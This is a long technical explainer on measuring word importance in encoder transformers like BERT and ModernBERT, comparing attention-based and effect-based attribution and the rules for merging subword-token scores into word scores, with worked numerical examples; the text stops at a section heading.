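# Word importance in encoder-only transformers: aggregating attention or measuring effects on the final embedding

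## Encoders, subword tokens and what word importance can mean

An encoder-only transformer is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can compare or classify. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Search systems use these vectors to find documents close in meaning to a query, and classifiers use them to sort film reviews or flag toxic messages. Encoders are smaller than large language models and need less computing power, and they are still heavily used. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor to BERT called ModernBERT. At the time, encoder-based retrieval models made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face hub, a public repository.

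People who build or rely on these systems often want to know which words of a text shaped the result. An attribution score is a number that measures how much one word, or one unit of the model's input, did so. Some methods derive the scores from attention weights, which the model computes while it mixes information between words. Others measure how much the output changes when a word varies. The two approaches can give different scores for the same sentence because of how an encoder works.

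### From words to tokens

An encoder receives the sentence "her ailments vanished" as a sequence of tokens rather than as three words. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes WordPiece, the procedure BERT uses. WordPiece splits the text at spaces and punctuation, then takes from each word the longest beginning that is in the vocabulary. It repeats this on the remainder until nothing is left. A token that starts inside a word begins with "##".

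The vocabulary contains "her" and "vanished" whole. It has no entry for "ailments", so the procedure settles for "ai", then "##lm", then "##ents". BERT also adds two special tokens, which belong to no word: [CLS] at the start, whose vector can stand for the whole text, and [SEP] at the end, which also separates two texts given together. The model's input is therefore

[CLS] her ai ##lm ##ents vanished [SEP]

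or seven tokens for three words.

The three tokens that make up "ailments" need not carry any meaning of their own. *Inexpensive Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2020) gives two medical examples. BERT's tokenizer splits "dementia" into "dem ##ent ##ia", and the ending "##ia" is a useful hint that the word names a disease. It splits "euthymia", which is not a disease, into "e ##uth ##ym ##ia", and the same ending makes a model likely to classify it as one. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues report that about 8% of the words in their data are split. That share is small, but the words that split are rare and technical ones, which are often what a user is asking about. Any method that scores tokens needs a rule for merging the scores of a word's pieces.

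### Through one layer

Number the tokens $i = 1, \dots, n$, with [CLS] at position 1 and, in the example, $n = 7$. BERT starts from one vector per token, a sum of three learned vectors that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, define as

$$x_i^{(0)} = e_{\text{token}(i)} + e_{\text{segment}(i)} + e_{\text{position}(i)}$$

The segment vector shows whether a token belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair, and the position vector gives the token's place in the sequence. Each vector has $d$ entries, where $d$ is 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 or 24 layers. Every layer takes in $n$ vectors and returns $n$ new ones of the same size. Below, $x_i$ is a layer's input at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ is its output at that position.

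A layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between tokens. It runs in $H$ parallel heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base. Each head $h$ computes three vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_i^h = x_i W_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_i^h = x_i W_V^h + b_V^h$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are parameters that the model learned in training. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much $i$ draws on $j$. The head takes their dot product, divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

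$$\alpha_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

This $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. Raw attention means these weights as the model computes them, with no correction. The head uses them to average the values, and a further matrix $W_O$ merges the results of all heads:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h, \qquad a_i = [z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H]\, W_O + b_O$$

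If the weight from [CLS] to "vanished" is 0.3 in some head, that head multiplies the value vector of "vanished" by 0.3 when it computes the weighted average for [CLS]. A three-word sentence with seven tokens has 49 such weights per head, or 7,056 across the 144 heads of BERT-base.

Attention is only half of a layer. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and BERT took over, the rest is

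$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + a_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\big)$$

Adding $x_i$ to $a_i$ is the residual connection. It carries a token's own vector forward beside whatever attention brought in. LN is layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales a vector $v$ using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its entries, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

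$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

FFN is the feed-forward network, two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ between them, which the layer applies to each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(u) = \phi(u W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

None of these later steps appears in the attention weights. The residual connection passes on $x_i$ whatever the weights are. The feed-forward network moves nothing between tokens, but it can amplify or cancel what attention has just brought to a position. In a BERT layer, the feed-forward matrices hold $8d^2$ parameters and the attention matrices only $4d^2$, since the inner vector of the feed-forward network is four times as long as $x_i$. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues against relying on raw attention because the weights describe only one part of the layer, and the other parts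 can change the mixture considerably.

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "vanished" also contains information from "her" and the three pieces of "ailments", so when [CLS] attends to that position in layer 8, it draws on a mixture of information from several tokens.

### The final embedding

After the last layer, $L$, the model holds $n$ vectors, and most applications need one. This is the final embedding, $s$. There are two usual ways to get it:

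$$s = x_1^{(L)} \quad \text{([CLS] pooling)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{(L)} \quad \text{(mean pooling)}$$

Devlin and colleagues feed the [CLS] vector to a classifier, but they warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned, or trained further for a task. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested embeddings with and without fine-tuning by comparing the similarity of paired sentences' embeddings with people's ratings of their similarity in meaning. Over seven test sets, the average rank correlation (times 100) was 29 for the [CLS] vector of BERT without fine-tuning and 55 for the mean of its output vectors. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 61. After fine-tuning on sentence pairs, a BERT-base model with mean pooling reached 75.

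So an accurate attribution score for the [CLS] vector of a BERT model that has not been fine-tuned may reveal little about the sentence's meaning, because the vector represents that meaning poorly. It makes sense to compute attributions for the model and pooling that the application uses.

Pooling also changes which computations affect $s$. With [CLS] pooling, the last layer's outputs at the other six positions have no influence on $s$, and the only attention weights that matter in that layer are those from [CLS]. With mean pooling, every position contributes, so "ailments" supplies three of the seven vectors in the average and "her" supplies one, only because the vocabulary has a single token for "her" but not for "ailments".

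### What changes in a newer encoder

Most research on word importance in encoders used the BERT of 2018 or close relatives. ModernBERT keeps the overall plan, but several details differ in ways that affect attribution. One is the place of normalisation. BERT normalises after each addition, an order known as post-norm. ModernBERT normalises the input of each sub-layer, which is pre-norm:

$$u_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{LN}(x_n)\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = u_i + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(u_i)\big)$$

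One more normalisation follows the last layer. ModernBERT also normalises the input vectors, so it omits the separate normalisation before the first attention step. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which makes training unstable without special care. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard. Pre-norm is useful for attribution because nothing rescales the residual path between layers. A token's last vector is its input vector plus what the attention and feed-forward steps added, with one normalisation at the end. In BERT, each of the 24 normalisations in the base model rescales everything that came before. A method whose formula assumes BERT's order of operations needs a new derivation for ModernBERT.

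Attention in ModernBERT is also partly local. In every third layer, each token attends to all others, but in the remaining layers it attends only within a sliding window of 128 tokens. "Her ailments vanished" fits within that window, so the example would show no difference. But ModernBERT accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, and in the local layers of a long document, [CLS] cannot attend directly to a word a few pages in. Information from that word can reach [CLS] only through a global layer or in steps through the tokens in between.

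ModernBERT also makes two smaller changes to the input. It replaces the learned position vector in the input sum with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention step. It also has a different tokenizer, based on byte-pair encoding, with 50,368 entries. Warner and colleagues kept [CLS] and [SEP], but word splits can differ from BERT's, and code that regroups pieces by searching for "##" will fail. To test attribution methods for bias, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on artificial token sequences with random labels, where no position or token should matter more than another. The methods still favoured particular positions or tokens in both models, and ModernBERT was not consistently less biased.

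### Important to what?

A word's importance can be measured only relative to a chosen quantity, called the target. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution for a function that returns a single number, such as a classifier's score for one chosen class. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so the user must first decide how to reduce $s$ to a single number.

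A class score does this directly. If the classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ for class $c$, the score is $f_c = w_c \cdot s$, and a change $\Delta s$ in the embedding alters the score by $w_c \cdot \Delta s$. A word can therefore move the embedding a long way and leave the score untouched, if it moves it at right angles to $w_c$. In search, the natural target is the similarity between $s$ and the embedding $t$ of another text, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

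$$\cos(s, t) = \frac{s \cdot t}{\lVert s \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Someone who has no class or second text in mind can measure a word's effect on the whole embedding as a distance between the original embedding $s$ and the embedding $s'$ of the changed input. Euclidean distance, $\lVert s - s' \rVert$, measures any change. Cosine distance, $1 - \cos(s, s')$, measures changes in direction but not in length.

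An invented example shows how much the results depend on this choice. Suppose embeddings have two entries and the full sentence gives $s = (4, 3)$. Let the class weights be $w_c = (1, 0)$ and the other text's embedding be $t = (0, 1)$. The last two columns give the original value minus the value after removing the word, so a positive number means the word supported the target.

| Word removed | New embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Fall in class score | Fall in similarity to $t$ |
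|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ailments | (4, 0) | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| vanished | (3, 4) | 1.41 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.2 |

Removing "ailments" changes the embedding most by either distance but has no effect on the class. "Her" ranks second by Euclidean distance and last by cosine distance, because removing it shortens the vector without changing its direction. Removing "vanished" raises the similarity, which neither distance can show because distances have no sign.

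The two distances probably disagree less in a real encoder than in this example. Before the learned scale and shift, layer normalisation gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, and the two distances always rank vectors of equal length the same way. A [CLS] vector comes straight out of a normalisation, so its length should vary little. The length of a mean of several vectors can vary more, because the mean is shorter when the vectors point in different directions. Reimers and Gurevych found that replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean or Manhattan distance left their results roughly the same, but they compared pairs of sentences across whole test sets, which is a coarser comparison than ranking the words of one sentence. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses cosine distance, citing earlier evidence favouring that measure for language models. Cosine distance also suits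 search systems that compare texts by cosine.

### Two ideas of what a score should report

The case for attention starts with the weights being part of the model's computation. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, their design could make models easier to interpret. Clark and colleagues say more definitely that an attention weight has a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, adds that [CLS] is a natural place to look in a BERT classifier, because it gathers information from the other tokens layer by layer and the prediction comes from its vector. Mihaila also objects that methods that mask or replace words must run the model many times, on altered sentences that may no longer make sense, whereas attention weights come from a single forward pass (one run from input to output)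 on the original sentence. However, ModernBERT uses FlashAttention, a set of fast routines that never store the full table of weights, so anyone who wants the weights has to run a slower implementation.

Researchers who measure effects hold that a word mattered to a result if a different word would have changed the result. They test this by varying the word or calculating a derivative. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues for this approach when a model developer wants to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction. Such measurements usually cover the whole path from input vectors to output, including the residual connections, normalisations and feed-forward networks. An attention weight reflects one point on that path, where the vectors may already combine information from several tokens. Bastings and Filippova are also unconvinced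 that attention is more convenient, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They concede that changing the input can produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change for that reason rather than because an important word is missing.

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Attention weights show exactly how a given head distributes its weight, and Bastings and Filippova accept this as a proper subject of research. But attention weights are only indirect evidence of how "ailments" affects the final embedding, and whether they are good evidence needs to be tested. Measuring effects also involves assumptions. The phrase "different had the word been different" doesn't specify whether the word is removed or replaced with a mask token, another word, or a slightly shifted vector. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution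 method involves such choices, and they ask researchers to report them along with the scores.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a method gives "ailments" the top score in the example. Most readers would agree with it because the word carries much of the content. Their agreement is evidence of plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. The paper defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For an encoder, this means how accurately the scores reflect what the model computes. If the embedding depends mostly on "her", the score for "ailments" is plausible but unfaithful.

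Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination as potentially the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. Human approval of the explanation cannot reveal this fault, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' work cannot reveal it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the right predictions, even though the highlights would not show how the model made them.

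Mihaila instead regards agreement with human annotators as the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, partly because tests of faithfulness have known defects. Mihaila's system, ExpNet, is a small network that learns from annotated examples to turn attention weights to and from [CLS] into importance scores. On three classification tasks, it matched human annotators' choice of words better than thirteen other methods. This is useful for showing readers the words they would have picked themselves, but it does not show whether BERT relied on those words. Someone trying to find out why a search engine returned the wrong document needs to know that.

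The defects Mihaila points to are real. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any interpretation simplifies the model and will go wrong on some inputs, so they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

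## Turning subword scores into word scores

A method that scores tokens returns three scores for "ailments", one for each of its tokens. To get a single score, a user has to identify the word's tokens and choose a rule for combining their scores, which can change which word ranks first.

Suppose that [CLS] attends to the tokens of "her ailments vanished" with the following invented weights in one head:

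| Token | Attention weight from [CLS] | Word index | Character offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | none | (0, 0) |
| her | 0.05 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| ai | 0.12 | 1 | (4, 6) |
| ##lm | 0.10 | 1 | (6, 8) |
| ##ents | 0.08 | 1 | (8, 12) |
| vanished | 0.20 | 2 | (13, 21) |
| [SEP] | 0.35 | none | (0, 0) |

The weights of the three pieces of "ailments" add up to 0.30, so the word ranks above "vanished" at 0.20 if we sum them, but below it if we average them, since the average is 0.10.

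### Matching tokens to words

The last two columns come from the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers' special powers* explains how to get them with the company's Transformers library. The `word_ids()` method returns the index of the word each token came from, and no index for special tokens. The offsets show which part of the original text each token covers. They count characters from zero and exclude the end position, so "ai" covers characters 4 and 5.

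Searching for the "##" prefix also works for BERT, but other tokenizers use other markers. According to Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, GPT-2's tokenizer replaces the space before a word with "Ġ", and T5's uses "▁". Both mark the start of a word, whereas "##" marks a continuation. In "Hello, how", GPT-2's tokenizer marks "how" but not the comma, so code that starts a new word only at a marker will attach the comma to "Hello". GPT-2's offsets for "how" also include the space, so they start one character earlier than BERT's.

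Tokenizers also differ in what they treat as a word. BERT's separates punctuation from letters before it looks for pieces, while T5's splits only at spaces and keeps the comma in "Hello,". "I'll" can be one word or two. A user who needs a particular definition can pass in a list of words instead of a string, and the word indices will refer to that list. However, the offsets will restart at zero for every word, so "vanished" would have offsets (0, 8) instead of (13, 21). The Hugging Face forum thread *Bug with tokernizer's offset mapping for NER problems?* discusses this problem.

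Regrouping tokens by hand is error-prone. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) used boundary markers and the spaces in the text to build word scores for two classifiers of biased news, and had to repair false words such as "tuesdayquoting". One repair rule splits a string where a common ending such as "day" runs into letters that could start another word, which risks splitting "daylight". Word indices avoid this guesswork when the software provides them. Hugging Face's *Encoding* documentation page for the version 1.0 release candidates of its Tokenizers library lists word indices and offsets as not yet available, so code that relies on them may need an earlier version.

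Another choice is whether to include special tokens. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with readers' eye movements, leaves them out and rescales the remaining weights in each sentence to proportions. In the example, [CLS] and [SEP] hold 0.45 of the weight. Dividing the summed word weights by the remaining 0.55 gives about 0.09 for "her", 0.55 for "ailments" and 0.36 for "vanished". The order stays the same, but the rescaled weights no longer show that the special tokens held almost half the total. This makes comparisons between sentences risky, because a word with a weight of 0.05 would rise to 0.50 in a sentence whose special tokens held 0.90.

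### Sum, mean, maximum or first piece

Let $r_i$ be the score of token $i$, and let word $w$ consist of $m_w$ pieces. The sum and the mean are

$$r_w^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \in w} r_i, \qquad r_w^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m_w} \sum_{i \in w} r_i$$

Two other common rules are to use the highest score among the word's pieces and to use the first piece's score. All four rules give the same score to a word that the tokenizer leaves whole.

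| Rule | her | ailments | vanished | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | ailments |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | vanished |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | vanished |
| First piece | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | vanished |

Summing suits additive scores, which add up to the quantity they explain. Two well-known methods produce them. SHAP averages the change in the target when a token joins different subsets of the other tokens, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one. With either method, the token scores total the difference between the target's value for the text and its value for the baseline, and summing within words preserves that total. Ghosh sums SHAP scores for this reason. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) also sums token scores to get word scores. Attention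 weights from a single token also have a fixed total. The 0.30 for "ailments" is the share of the head's weighted average that comes from its three pieces.

Sums favour words with many pieces, though. If the head spread its weight evenly over all seven tokens, "ailments" would score 3/7 and "vanished" 1/7. The advantage goes mostly to rare words. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) tests BERT's vectors on pairs of words. Among nouns with a single meaning, words in pairs where BERT split both were roughly 160 times rarer than words in pairs where it split neither, judging by average log frequency. A list of "most important words" based on sums may therefore include some words because they are missing from the vocabulary and were split into pieces.

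Dividing by the number of pieces removes that advantage. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, do this for models that read a document's text, layout and images together. They first sum the scores of every input feature in a group, such as a word or an image patch, and then multiply by a scaling factor:

$$r_k = \frac{\min_{k'} |G_{k'}|}{|G_k|} \sum_{i \in G_k} r_i$$

Here $|G_k|$ is the number of features in group $k$, and the numerator is the size of the smallest group. In Saifullah and colleagues' setting, each token has 768 features, which are the entries of its input vector. A one-token word keeps its score and a three-token word has its score divided by three, so a word's score becomes the mean over its tokens. They scale the scores this way so that large groups don't look important only because they have more features.

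Taking the mean dilutes attention that falls on only some of a word's pieces. If the whole 0.30 fell on "ai", the mean would still be 0.10, as if the two pieces with no attention were evidence against the word. The mean also doesn't preserve the total, since the three word scores now add up to 0.35 instead of 0.55. It is best read as a rate per token. Multiplying it by seven, the number of tokens in the input, shows how a word compares with an even spread of attention. Per token, "ailments" gets 0.7 times as much as it would under an even spread, and "vanished" gets 1.4 times as much. This comparison can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much the word contributed altogether.

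Taking the maximum suits finding words with at least one strong piece. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used it to align attention scores with words in eye-tracking data. The maximum still favours words split into many pieces, because a word with four pieces has four chances of a high score. It can also give the wrong sign when scores are signed. If one piece scores +0.1 and another −0.5, the maximum is +0.1 although the word's net effect is negative.

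Taking the first piece's score is hard to justify for attribution, since it ignores everything after "e" in "e ##uth ##ym ##ia". The rule is more common for choosing a word's vector, as in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026). Even there, relying on one piece can lose information. Garí Soler and colleagues compared the similarity of BERT's word vectors with a reference measure of similarity in meaning. For pairs of single-meaning nouns that BERT had split, the rank correlation was 0.43 when they averaged the vectors of all the pieces and 0.26 when they kept only the longest piece. The test used word vectors, so it doesn't show how to merge importance scores, but it suggests that a word's content is spread over its pieces.

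Library defaults are a poor guide because they may serve another purpose. Hugging Face's tool for finding names in text offers the first score, the maximum and two kinds of average, but no sum. Its scores are probabilities that each token belongs to a name, and adding several of them could give a total above 1. The two averages can also give different results. BERT's tokenizer splits "Hugging Face" into "Hu", "##gging" and "Face", and averaging the three token scores gives 0.980, while averaging within "Hugging" first gives 0.982. A sum stays the same whether a user adds the token scores directly or first merges tokens into words and words into phrases.

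Papers do not always describe clearly how they combine token scores. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that sums SHAP scores over a word's tokens, but its worked example gives "tasty" a score of 1.01, which is the average of 0.73 and 1.29 rather than their sum, 2.02. Papers that publish word scores should therefore state the rule they used, and anyone reproducing the scores has to check the code. It also helps to keep the token scores, because merging them hides which piece scored high. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an additive method for language models, notes that a high score on one piece can point to the part of a word that triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

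### Merging a whole attention matrix

The weights so far all come from one token, [CLS]. A full attention matrix $A$ has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention, so "ailments" takes up three rows and three columns. Clark and colleagues sum the weights that go to a word's pieces and average the weights that come from them. If the three pieces of "ailments" give "vanished" weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, then the weight from "ailments" to "vanished" is their average, 0.3.

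Two small matrices express the rule. Count each special token as a unit of its own, so that the example has seven tokens and five units. The column-summing matrix $S$ is 7 × 5 and the row-averaging matrix $R$ is 5 × 7:

$$S_{jw} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{wi} = \begin{cases} 1/m_w & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

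The word-level matrix is $RAS$. Its rows still sum to 1, as attention weights should. To see this, write $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones. Every token belongs to exactly one unit, so $S\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. The softmax makes each row of $A$ sum to 1, so $A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, and each row of $R$ is an average, so $R\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. Hence

$$(RAS)\mathbf{1} = RA\mathbf{1} = R\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

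Other combinations break this property. Summing the rows as well would make the row for "ailments" add up to 3, and averaging the columns would make the row for [CLS] add up to 0.80 in the example. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages in both directions when it merges token-to-token attributions into sentence-to-sentence ones, so its scores measure the average strength of connection between two sentences rather than a share.

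Clark and colleagues designed their rule to compare attention heads with grammatical annotations, which apply to whole words. It worked well for that purpose. In one layer 8 head, direct objects attended most to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for a simple guess based on position. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) uses the tokenizer's word indices to apply the same rule, then compares attention with eye movements and brain activity.

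For a mean-pooled embedding, averaging rows within each word can give misleading scores. The three pieces of "ailments" have a combined weight of 3/7 in the mean, but averaging the rows of the word-level matrix would give the word a weight of only 1/5. To measure the pooled vector's last-layer attention to each word, a user should average the seven token rows of $A$ and merge only the columns.

### Merging after combining layers

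Some methods multiply the attention matrices of all layers to trace attention from the last layer back to the input. Attention rollout is the best-known example. That raises the question of whether to merge the pieces in each layer or only at the end. Take two layers, with $A_1$ first and $A_2$ second. Merging at the end gives

$$R A_2 A_1 S$$

while merging in each layer before multiplying gives

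$$(R A_2 S)(R A_1 S) = R A_2\, S R\, A_1 S$$

The second expression has an extra $SR$ in the middle. This 7 × 7 matrix replaces each piece's row with the average of its word's rows, which removes any first-layer difference between "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" before the second layer's weights apply.

The running numbers show the effect. Let [CLS] attend to the three pieces with weights 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 in the second layer, and let the pieces attend to "vanished" with weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 in the first. The contribution that reaches [CLS] from "vanished" through "ailments" is

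$$0.12 \times 0.6 + 0.10 \times 0.1 + 0.08 \times 0.2 = 0.098$$

Merging first gives 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.090, which is close to the token-level result. But if the second-layer weights were 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the token-level result would be 0.171 and the merged result would still be 0.090. [CLS] would then draw almost entirely on "ai", the piece that took in most from "vanished", and early merging would lose that connection.

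The two orders agree if the rows of $A_1 S$ are equal within each word, that is, if all pieces of a word distribute their attention over words in the same way. Averaging those rows then changes nothing, so $SR A_1 S = A_1 S$. The two orders also agree if the second layer spreads its attention evenly over the pieces of each word. Neither condition holds in general, and merging early would insert the averaging step 11 times across BERT-base's 12 layers. It is safer to do all the calculations on tokens and merge once, at the end.

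### Treating the word as one unit

Attention-based methods have to merge scores because the model computes a separate weight for each piece. A method that changes the input can instead remove or replace all three pieces of "ailments" at once and record a single effect, so it needs no merging rule. Masking all of a word's pieces together is called whole-word masking.

The results can differ sharply from merged scores. Suppose the target stays the same as long as any one piece of "ailments" remains. Removing one piece at a time then has no effect, so the piece scores sum to 0, even though removing the whole word changes the target. The sum can also be larger than the effect of removing the word. If removing any single piece lowers the target by 1, and removing all three also lowers it by 1, the piece scores sum to 3.

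*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes both routes for SHAP. Its "indirect" method sums token scores, and its "direct" method adds and drops whole units from the start. The paper justifies summing by noting that the scores have a fixed total and assuming that features act independently. Words in a sentence often don't act independently, and then the two methods disagree even though both preserve the total. Suppose the target is 1 when "ai", "##lm", "##ents" and "vanished" are all present and 0 otherwise. SHAP gives each token 1/4, so summing gives "ailments" 3/4 and "vanished" 1/4, only because "ailments" is split into more tokens. With whole words as units, each word gets 1/2.

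The direct method also has fewer subsets to try. The example's five ordinary tokens have 32 subsets, while its three words have only 8. SHAP normally samples subsets at random, so its scores vary from run to run. When there are fewer subsets, the same number of samples covers a larger share of them. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same inputs, using four models and three datasets, and measured how much the top quarter of the scores overlapped between runs. They grouped tokens into sentences rather than words. The direct sentence scores were more stable than token scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, whereas the summed sentence scores often varied more than token scores. A word has far fewer tokens than a sentence, so the gain for words is probably smaller.

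Word-level evidence comes from research on speech models. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech model nine times for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. Because the nine versions were almost equally accurate, they assumed that the versions relied on similar parts of a recording and that a reliable attribution method should produce similar scores for each version. They measured reliability as the average overlap between the top 20% of scores in each pair of versions.

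One task was to identify the action, object and location in a spoken command, which depends on particular words. When Shen and colleagues scored short stretches of sound and averaged the scores over each word, the overlap never exceeded 0.6. It was much higher when they altered the sound of a whole word at a time. This advantage did not extend to identifying a speaker or their gender. For those tasks they found no consistently reliable combination of method and input, and they suggest that models use cues spread over the whole recording.

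There is less reason to expect such a large gap in text. At 16,000 samples per second, a half-second spoken word has 8,000 input values, each with a tiny and noisy effect, and neighbouring values are highly redundant. "Ailments" has only three pieces, and most words have one, in which case the two approaches are identical. The speech study also measured consistency between models, not faithfulness, and consistent scores can still be wrong. Still, averaging did not make the fine-grained speech scores reliable, and there is no reason to expect it to fix noisy token scores in text. Changing all of "ailments" at once directly measures the whole word's effect on an embedding, while a merged score also depends on how the tokenizer split the word.

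## Reading word importance from the attention weights of one layer

The simplest attribution method treats the tokens with the highest attention weights in one layer as the most important. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to classifiers that flag biased news sentences, scoring each token by the attention weight from [CLS] to that token in the last layer.

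### Extracting and displaying the weights

The software may not return the weights by default, because FlashAttention and similar fast routines, known as fused kernels, don't store them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several, including PyTorch's SDPA. In the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech model Whisper found that only the slower "eager" implementation returned weights, not FlashAttention or SDPA. In Hugging Face's library, a user can load a model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and run it with `output_attentions=True`. The model then returns an $n \times n$ table of weights for every head in every layer.

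The last layer is the usual choice because its output feeds directly into the final embedding. Which weights to read from it depends on the pooling. For [CLS] pooling, take the row of weights from [CLS]. For mean pooling, average the attention that each token receives from all positions. With an average over heads as well, the two scores for token $j$ are

$$r_j^{\text{CLS}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{1j}^h, \qquad r_j^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{nH} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^h$$

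The reason for the second formula becomes clear if we average one head's output over all positions:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^h \right) v_j^h$$

The bracketed term is the weight of token $j$'s value vector in the averaged output. The [CLS] row is one of the $n$ rows in that average, but with [CLS] pooling it is the only row that affects the embedding. If pooling skips some positions, such as the padding added to short texts in a batch, the average over rows should skip them too.

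The remaining steps are to decide what to do with [CLS] and [SEP], sum the scores of each word's pieces, and colour the words by score. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, a free tool for examining attention more closely. Its attention-head view draws lines between tokens for chosen heads in a layer, its model view shows all layers and heads at once, and its neuron view shows how queries and keys produce the weights. According to the *BertViz* package page, it runs in Jupyter and Colab notebooks and works with most Hugging Face models.

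### Attention to [SEP]

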